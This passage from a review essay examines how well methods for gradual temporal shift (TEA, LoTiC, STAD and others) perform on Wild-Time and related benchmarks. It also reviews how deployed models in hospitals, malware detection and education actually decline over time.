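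The ablation results fit this. The table gives average accuracy on later periods, in percent.

| Dataset | Pooled training | Expert for the last period | Equal average of all experts | Full TEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook | 88.46 | 95.42 | 95.41 | 95.95 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 59.76 | 60.49 | 60.54 | 62.45 |
| HuffPost | 71.50 | 71.33 | 71.43 | 72.12 |
| arXiv | 52.38 | 54.57 | 53.79 | 55.23 |
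| CLEAR, 10 classes | 81.20 | 81.53 | 82.12 | 83.16 |
| CLEAR, 100 classes | 63.19 | 63.16 | 66.32 | 66.96 |

The last expert alone provides 7.0 of the 7.5 points that TEA gains over pooled training on the portraits, and 2.2 of the 2.9 points on the preprints. This expert was trained on all the past data and then adjusted to the latest period, so it is a much stronger recent-data baseline than a model trained on the latest period alone.

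TEA's gains on CLEAR probably have little to do with time. With ten classes, pooled training scores 80.8% in the first test period and 81.2% on average over all five, so there is no decline to correct. TEA still gains 2 points, and almost 4 with 100 classes, where an equal average of the experts provides most of the gain. Averaging several models tends to cancel their individual mistakes whether or not the data are changing.

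The paper also includes a control that shuffles the order of the past periods to imitate abrupt shifts. Accuracy fell from 95.95% to 95.47% on the portraits and from 62.45% to 60.85% on the satellite images. This is close to a direct test of Wild-Time's claim on real data, and the benefit of a smooth history is about 0.5 points on the portraits and 1.6 on the satellite images. These figures may overstate the benefit of the trend itself, because shuffling also hides which period is the most recent. With shuffled periods, TEA did about as well as DiWA, which averages models and ignores dates.

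Two of the methods that forecast change, gradient interpolation and DRAIN, also appear in these comparisons. Gradient interpolation got the best average on the portraits, at 96.37%, but it took too much compute to apply fully to the larger networks, where a single pass through the data could take 400 GPU-hours. The version tested on the other Wild-Time datasets was therefore applied only to the final layer and skipped the fine-tuning stage, and it scored 3 to 9 points below pooled training. In a separate comparison where the periods arrived one at a time, DRAIN, which forecasts the next set of weights, did no better on the portraits than plain sequential training (94.71% against 94.72%).

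### Portraits with different cut-offs

All of these papers use the yearbook portraits, but they train on different years. TEA trains on 16 four-year periods, ending in about 1993. FreKoo++ samples 40 years and trains on the first 28, which would end in the late 1980s if the sample is evenly spread. Both therefore test mainly on years after the 1970s and 1980s, the decades in which Wild-Time's models were least accurate.

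Cai and colleagues evaluated LoTiC, which continued the rotation of the crescents well, on nearly the same split as Wild-Time. They trained it on 1930 to 1969, in two-year periods, and tested it on 1970 to 2013. They started from DINOv2, a large network pretrained on other images, whereas Wild-Time used a small network. The table shows accuracy in percent with the smaller version of DINOv2.

| Comparison | Training data end | Network | Pooled training | Favoring recent data | Best trend method |
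|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild-Time | 1970 | small | 79.5 | 82.0 | none tested |
| LoTiC | 1969 | large, pretrained | 86.2 | 88.3 | 90.7 (LoTiC) |
| FreKoo++ | late 1980s | small | 91.4 | 89.0 | 94.6 (FreKoo++) |
| TEA | about 1993 | small | 88.5 | 95.4 | 96.4 (gradient interpolation) |

Scores are comparable only within a row. When Cai and colleagues ran TEA on their own split, it scored 85.6%, slightly below pooled training, so its 95.95% on a different split is not evidence that it outperforms LoTiC, which scored 90.7%.

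The best trend method beats the recent-data option by 2.4 points in the LoTiC comparison, 5.6 in FreKoo++ and 1.0 in TEA. The large lead in FreKoo++ is partly due to weak recent-data baselines, which did worse than pooled training. In the TEA comparison, the last expert did 7 points better than pooled training. Single years have few portraits, so a model that follows them closely may overfit. A fairer test would compare FreKoo++ with a model like TEA's last expert on the same split.

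LoTiC's result on the portraits is probably the best evidence that a method can exploit a real gradual trend. With the larger version of DINOv2, its error was 6.1%, compared with 12.5% for pooled training, 10.9% for sequential fine-tuning and about 9.8% for the best rival. The test also used the hardest of the splits and required forecasting 44 years ahead.

The advantage depends on the assumed form of the change, however. Cai and colleagues tried three ways of letting the core of LoTiC's correction vary with time, and also let the larger matrices around it vary. With the smaller version of DINOv2, the errors were:

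| What changes over time | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (pooled training) | 13.8% |
| The core, multiplied by the same matrix at each step | 9.3% |
| The core, as a learned function of the date | 11.5% |
| The core, generated by a recurrent network | 12.9% |
| One or both of the surrounding matrices | 33.3% to 51.5% |

Sequential fine-tuning had an error of 11.7% on the same test. The recurrent version did worse, the learned function of the date did only slightly better, and only the version with a constant rule of change did clearly better. When the larger matrices could vary freely, the error was close to that of guessing in two of the three cases, even though the shift was the same. A flexible model of change has too many ways to fit 20 past periods and still be wrong about later ones.

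It would also help to freeze LoTiC's core at its value for 1969 and test that model on all later portraits, which the published ablation doesn't do. If the frozen model did as well as the moving version, the benefit would come from fitting the past better and not from continuing the trend.

LoTiC received no future portraits, but its pretrained network, DINOv2, may already have had features suited to them. Meta released DINOv2 in 2023 after training it on web images, many of which probably show people with the hairstyles and clothes of the later test years. Pooled training and fine-tuning had the same advantage, so it doesn't explain why LoTiC beat them, but it does make the result weaker evidence about forecasting an unseen future.

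### Adapting to later data without labels

A developer who can see the new portraits but not their labels doesn't have to forecast what they look like. Schirmer and colleagues tested whether a model of gradual change helps in this case. Their method, STAD, adapts only a trained network's final layer, which contains one *prototype* per class. The network turns each image into a list of features and predicts the class whose prototype best matches them.

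For each new batch of images, STAD assumes that the class prototypes have moved slightly. It estimates which class each image belongs to, moves each prototype towards the images in its class, and repeats. One version (STAD-Gauss) lets the prototypes move freely, and another (STAD-vMF) uses less compute and tracks only their directions.

The researchers tested it on the portraits, on satellite images, and on EVIS, a collection of product and vehicle photographs from 2009 to 2020. The table shows average accuracy (%) when the classes arrive in random order.

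| Method | Portraits | EVIS | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 81.30 | 56.59 | 68.94 |
| Re-estimated signal statistics | 84.54 | 45.72 | 67.60 |
| CoTTA | 84.35 | 46.13 | 68.50 |
| SHOT | 85.17 | 45.93 | 68.02 |
| T3A | 83.49 | 57.63 | 66.77 |
| STAD-vMF | 85.50 | 56.67 | 68.87 |
| STAD-Gauss | 86.22 | – | – |

On the portraits, STAD-Gauss gained 4.9 points overall and about 10 in some years of the 1980s. SHOT, which doesn't model change over time, gained 3.9, and re-estimating the network's signal statistics gained 3.2, so modeling change explicitly added about one point over the better of these two simpler methods. On the satellite images, no method improved on the frozen model. On EVIS, the methods that adapt the whole network lost more than 10 points, while those that adapt only the final layer gained at most one.

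STAD did much better on the satellite images when they were sorted by class, reaching 86.25%. Sorting helps because nearly every image in a batch then shows the same kind of land use, so recognizing a few of them helps with the rest, much as the bursts of uploads helped the predictors on CLOC. The gain is unrelated to how land use changes over the years. LAME, which has no model of change over time, also improved, reaching 83.05%.

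Schirmer and colleagues then removed the link between each batch's prototypes and the previous ones. On the portraits, the accuracy of STAD-vMF fell from 85.50% to 61.03%, and they conclude that modeling the dynamics is crucial. But 61% is also 20 points below the frozen model's accuracy. Without the link, STAD sorts each batch into two groups from scratch, often by something other than the recorded gender. The link prevents this by keeping the prototypes near their previous positions.

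That benefit comes from gradual change, not from extrapolation. In STAD-vMF, the most likely new direction of a prototype is its old direction, so the method assumes that the next batch will resemble the last one and doesn't predict where the prototypes are heading. It works for the same reason that self-training works on slowly rotating digits.

Schirmer and colleagues also adapted models to photographs of objects with gradually increasing corruption. Over five levels of severity, the frozen model averaged 73.46% accuracy and CoTTA averaged 88.23%, a gain of almost 15 points. CoTTA removed 56% of the frozen model's errors, whereas STAD-Gauss removed 26% on the portraits and no method removed any on the satellite images. STAD-vMF gained only 3.5 points on the corrupted photographs. Noise and blur mostly affect the early layers of a network, which CoTTA can adjust and STAD leaves fixed. When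 a field becomes a housing estate, the content of the image changes, and adjusting for brightness or noise doesn't help. Large gains on corruption benchmarks, even gradual ones, are therefore a poor guide to how well methods can adapt to changes over time.

### Language models

Forecasting all of a language model's weights takes a lot of memory. On the rotating crescents, Koodos needed 2,000 times as many trainable parameters as ordinary fine-tuning of the same small language model, and it ran out of memory on larger ones. LoTiC adds at most about 0.5% to the number of trainable parameters, so Cai and colleagues could apply it to a model with 8 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found that language models fine-tuned on neighboring periods change in similar directions, which gave Cai and colleagues some reason to expect the weights to follow a regular path.

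The headline and preprint splits match Wild-Time's, although the preprints are a sample of 170,000. The table gives error rates in percent on the later years.

| Task | Language model | Pooled training | Sequential fine-tuning | TEA | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuffPost | DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | 29.2 | 29.1 | 30.1 | 28.4 |
| HuffPost | Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 30.7 | 31.8 | 29.7 | 27.9 |
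| HuffPost | LLaMA-3 (8 billion) | 19.3 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.0 |
| arXiv | DistilBERT | 54.1 | 56.9 | 53.4 | 51.8 |
| arXiv | Qwen3 | 53.2 | 54.5 | 51.1 | 48.4 |
| arXiv | LLaMA-3 | 43.5 | 41.8 | 42.8 | 42.6 |

With the two smaller models, LoTiC beats both pooled training and sequential fine-tuning by 0.7 to 6.1 points. With LLaMA-3, its lead on headlines is only 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between training runs, and sequential fine-tuning does better on preprints. The choice of language model matters far more than the choice of training method. On headlines, replacing DistilBERT with LLaMA-3 reduces error by 10 points, even without a method for handling time.

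LLaMA-3 dates from 2024 and Qwen3 from 2025, and their training text probably covers the news from 2016 to 2018 and many of the preprints, so evaluating them on the later years doesn't really test them on future data. DistilBERT gives a cleaner test because it dates from 2019, so the preprints from 2020 to 2022 must have been new to it. In that test, LoTiC improves on pooled training by 2.3 points.

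Cai and colleagues also evaluated text generation by training models on news articles from 2012 to 2017 and testing them on articles from 2018 to 2021. Given the first 100 to 200 words of an article, the model generates the next sentence. ROUGE-L measures how many words that sentence shares, in the same order, with the real one. With LLaMA-3, pooled training scored 12.2, sequential fine-tuning 11.5 and LoTiC 14.3. With Qwen3, the scores were 11.4, 10.7 and 13.0.

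Here prediction beat simple updating with both models, and updating was worse than ignoring the dates. But ROUGE-L rewards shared wording, so a model could score higher by matching the style of news writing more closely, without any information about later events. Both models' pretraining data probably also included news from the test years. Articles published after a model's release would be a stricter test of whether extrapolated weights help with events that its training data didn't cover.

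## How models decline in use

A benchmark of gradual shifts represents real use only to the extent that models in use decline gradually. Researchers have followed models over months or years in hospitals, app stores and schools. Some declined slowly, others broke within weeks, and a few did not decline at all.

### Models that age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, simulated 20,000 deployments with four common types of model and 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. For each deployment they picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from a randomly chosen number of days dT later. They measured how much the mean squared error (MSE) had grown:

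E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

Performance degraded with age in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, but in different ways. In some combinations, errors grew at most linearly. In others, they stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. On one weather dataset, a neural network was accurate for about a year before it began to fail, while a linear model with the same training and test data stayed accurate for several years. In a third pattern, errors became more variable, so some old models did well and others badly.

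*High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, points out that the 91% is not an estimate of how many models in use will degrade. The figure also can't show how common sudden shifts are, because Vela and colleagues chose only datasets in which the quantity to be predicted never changed abruptly. They found abrupt failures even on these datasets.

Their charts also plot error against a model's age rather than calendar date, which can disguise a sudden change in the inputs. Suppose the training dates are spread evenly over four years and the inputs change overnight at the end of the fourth. A quarter of the models will have passed that date by age one, half by age two and three-quarters by age three. The average error then rises in a straight line with age, although every model failed overnight. The median error stays flat for two years and then jumps. Between ages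 one and three, some models do well and others badly. One sudden change could therefore produce all three patterns, depending on which curve one looks at.

### A break that looks like a slope

Calendar averages can hide a break too. Suppose a model is 90% accurate until 30 June 2015 and 70% accurate from the next day. A second model declines steadily from 90% to 70% between July 2014 and June 2016. Their yearly averages are almost the same:

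| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight break in mid-2015 | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Steady two-year decline | 89% | 80% | 71% |

With a few hundred test examples a year, a one-point difference is well within the range expected by chance, so nobody could tell the two apart. Monthly figures would separate them easily if each month had enough examples.

In *AI Gone Astray*, Yang, Karstens and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital. The models used the same kinds of information as a commercial tool from Epic, a maker of hospital record systems. The researchers trained them on records from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on three-year blocks. The table shows the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for a neural network, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

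| Inputs | 2008–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2016 | 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With diagnosis codes | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |

The hospital's switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes in October 2015 could explain the apparent six-year decline in the first row. A model trained on the old edition of the International Classification of Diseases could not use the new codes. The 2014–2016 block combines 21 months before the switch with 15 months after it, which is enough to produce an intermediate score.

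Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by training a new model without the diagnosis codes. The total loss shrank from 0.20 to 0.045, so the switch caused most of it. In the later years doctors also took fewer early microbiology samples, which affects when a patient counts as having sepsis, but the researchers did not test whether this contributed to the rest of the loss.

The switch was abrupt. In *Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems*, Ellis, Hsu and colleagues (2020) examined insurance claims for more than 18 million Americans and found that 99.8% of diagnoses in October 2015 already used the new codes. In two common systems for grouping diagnoses, about one category in six immediately grew or shrank by at least 20%. Recorded heart attacks more than doubled in one system and hardly changed in the other, so the increase came from how the first system sorted the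 codes, not from a change in people's health.

Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023), in *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, trained a model on insurance claims up to 2013 to predict heart failure and stroke. Its monthly AUC declined gradually overall but fell rapidly between October and December 2015, even though they had already translated the old codes into the new ones. The timing suggests that the code switch caused the rapid fall, though, unlike Yang and colleagues, they did not repeat the test without codes.

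Uncertain dates can also blur a break. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) used records from the same Boston hospital to train a separate model for each year from 2008 to 2019, then tested each model on every year. The models did best within two periods, roughly before and after the code switch, with what seemed to be some transition years in between. But the public version of these records gives dates only to within three years, so the year assigned to an admission can be off by one. The researchers warn that this may also have exaggerated the separation between the periods, although they reached the same main conclusions with three-year blocks.

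Wild-Time's two hospital tasks also use codes from this database, and the switch happened during their first test block. Some of the decline that Yao and colleagues call gradual may therefore come from the switch, which took effect overnight.

### Other breaks in hospital data

The same hospital had an even sharper break in 2008, when it replaced its record system and every measurement got a new identifier. Heart rate, for example, changed from item 211 to item 220045. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, found that the AUC of one model for predicting death fell by up to 0.29. Most models did not recover quickly, even when the researchers retrained them every year on all earlier records. When the researchers instead combined the 181 raw measurements into 68 clinical concepts, with one entry for heart rate, the drop was only 0.06.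 Most of the drop therefore came from how the hospital stored the data, not from changes in patients or treatment.

The COVID-19 pandemic produced a different kind of break. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied a score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate each patient's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. They kept the formula fixed, flagged the tenth of veterans with the highest scores each December, and looked at outcomes the following March. These percentages follow from their yearly counts:

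| Year of score | Flagged veterans who were hospitalized or died | Share of all such cases that were flagged | All veterans who were hospitalized or died |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 18% | 48% | 3.8% |
| 2017 | 19% | 48% | 3.9% |
| 2018 | 18% | 47% | 3.9% |
| 2019 | 16% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 2020 | 14% | 48% | 3.0% |

The share of correct flags fell by 4 points in four years, but it did not change until the scores from December 2019. The outcomes for those scores were from March 2020, the first month of the pandemic in most of the US. With only one score a year, the data can't show how the change unfolded within that year.

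Nearly the whole decline comes from a drop in hospitalizations and deaths. The score always flags a tenth of veterans, so when fewer veterans are hospitalized or die, fewer of the flags are correct. The score still caught about half of all cases, so the model itself does not appear to be failing. Kolla and colleagues also found changes in inputs such as office visits and telehealth use, but retraining the model without the inputs most associated with drift did not reduce the drift.

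Comparing data over long periods can hide a brief shift. At seven hospitals in Toronto, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, detected no pandemic shift when they compared the periods before and during the pandemic as a whole. With a 14-day moving window, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown. They also found shifts at one hospital when the number of certain blood tests changed. After one of these shifts, the AUC for patients with respiratory diseases fell by 0.12. But a switch to a more sensitive heart test at two other hospitals produced no detectable shift, so an abrupt change does not necessarily affect a model.

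### Slow decline, and none

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) provides the best recent evidence of gradual decline in deployed systems. It followed four clinical systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models. Their AUCs fell by between 0.02 and 0.07 from validation to the period after the first six months. The predicted risks became less accurate sooner. In the first six months, the AUC of a system that predicts which patients will deteriorate fell only from 0.82 to 0.81, but its *calibration slope*, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too cautious, fell from 1.01 to 0.88. The slope fell to 0.71 afterward.

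Kopanitsa used monthly data and found the same pattern with other window lengths, so this decline is unlikely to be a product of averaging. Scores fell most when more inputs were missing or arrived late, but this association does not establish the cause. The sample probably favors slow decline, because the study left out systems that developers had retrained or adjusted during the period, and developers would have been more likely to repair a system that failed suddenly.

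Some systems don't decline in the period studied. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* reports on a tool that predicts the results of blood cultures. From October 2021 to September 2022, its average AUC was 0.78, within the range found in its original tests, even though the hospital kept changing its COVID-19 rules and the tool's training data included no COVID-19 patients.

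An overall score can stay stable while a shift affects some patients, because averaging over people can hide a change just as averaging over months can. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) tested 1,010 prediction tasks built from claims between 2015 and 2020. It found a temporal shift in the whole population for 9.7% of the tasks, but in at least one subgroup for 93.0%.

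### Malware detectors

Malware authors change their programs partly to avoid detection, so a detector's training data can become outdated quickly, but published results hid this for years. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, noted that some Android malware detectors had F1 scores of up to 0.99, where 1 means no missed malware and no false alarms. Many evaluations had trained detectors on apps newer than the ones in the test, or had used an unrealistic proportion of malware. Pendlebury and colleagues built a framework that requires training apps to be older than test apps and the proportion of malware to be realistic, and used it to re-evaluate three detectors on 129,000 apps from three years. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even with retraining.

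Results with dated splits show large but not always steady losses. In *Moirae* (2026), the detector CL-Malware was trained on apps from 2011 to 2016, and its accuracy fell from 92.5% on 2017 apps to 61.5% on 2021 apps. *MARD* (2026) reports that CL-Malware's F1 score stayed near 90% from 2017 to 2019 and that its accuracy was 71.4% in 2021. Detectors with a fixed set of features declined little in 2017 and 2018 but steeply from 2019. Both papers introduce rival detectors, which left little incentive to get the best performance from the older ones. They attribute the losses to changes in Android and in malware but do not test which change was responsible. Yearly scores also can't show whether the 2019 drop took a month or the whole year.

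Longer datasets would help show whether drift is gradual, but some papers that introduce them assume it is. *LAMDA* (2025), with over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, defines concept drift as "gradual shifts" in the features. It has no apps from 2015, so a sudden change that year would appear only as a difference between 2014 and 2016.

Shorter windows reveal sharper changes. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) used two-month windows with regular retraining. Accuracy stayed around 98% for four malware families but dropped to 60% in the middle of the year for a fifth, wacatac. The paper nevertheless concludes that drift accumulates gradually, because its measures of drift predicted changes in accuracy even less well with two-week windows. This evidence is weak because shorter windows contain fewer examples and their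 scores are noisier.

*A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found no significant trend over nine months in the share of Windows malware that its detector caught. The language model behind the detector is newer than the malware, so it may have learned about these samples in pretraining. With the same thresholds, the detector missed about half of the malware in a collection from another source and period, so its stability over the nine months was a poor guide to how it would handle a larger change.

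### Models of students

In *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, Lee, Frenk and colleagues (2025) tested models that predict whether a student will answer the next exercise correctly. They used data from an online learning platform for the school years 2019–20 to 2023–24. Because the number of users varied greatly, they used samples of equal size. They trained models on each year and tested them on that year and all later ones.

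All of the models declined. After four years, a simple model that estimates the chance that a student has mastered each skill had lost about 0.03 in AUC. The most complex model, a neural network that uses a student's earlier exercises, had lost about 0.17. Its F1 score fell most steeply in the first year, while that of a smaller version of the same network fell almost in a straight line. As with the weather data, the shape of the decline depended on the model as well as on the data.

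The simpler models seemed to stop declining after three or four years, but there is little data to support this. Only one pair of school years is four years apart, 2019–20 and 2023–24, and the first of these includes the school closures of spring 2020. Lee, Frenk and colleagues say that their method can't explain what changed. The closures are an obvious possible cause, as is the change in who used the platform, which had 437,500 students in 2020–21 and 50,896 in 2023–24. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that large, sudden changes in the student population could harm the simple model.

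### Slow is not the same as easy

These studies show when accuracy fell, and sometimes why, but they can't show that slow changes were easier to handle than sudden ones, because the two kinds also differed in size, cause and task. The new record system in 2008 lowered one model's AUC by 0.29, while the slow declines in Kopanitsa's study were at most 0.07, but nobody knows how large the declines in that study would have been if the same changes had happened overnight.

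Sudden changes are sometimes easier to correct because people know what happened, an advantage that accuracy curves don't show. Nestor and colleagues could undo most of the damage from the new record system by matching old identifiers to new ones. Kopanitsa had no such mapping for inputs that went missing a little more often each month.

Most of these studies also followed models that nobody updated, so they don't test tracking. None of them tests whether a method can extrapolate a trend. If some hospitals had adopted the new diagnosis codes overnight and others had phased them in over several years, researchers could have compared sudden and gradual change directly.
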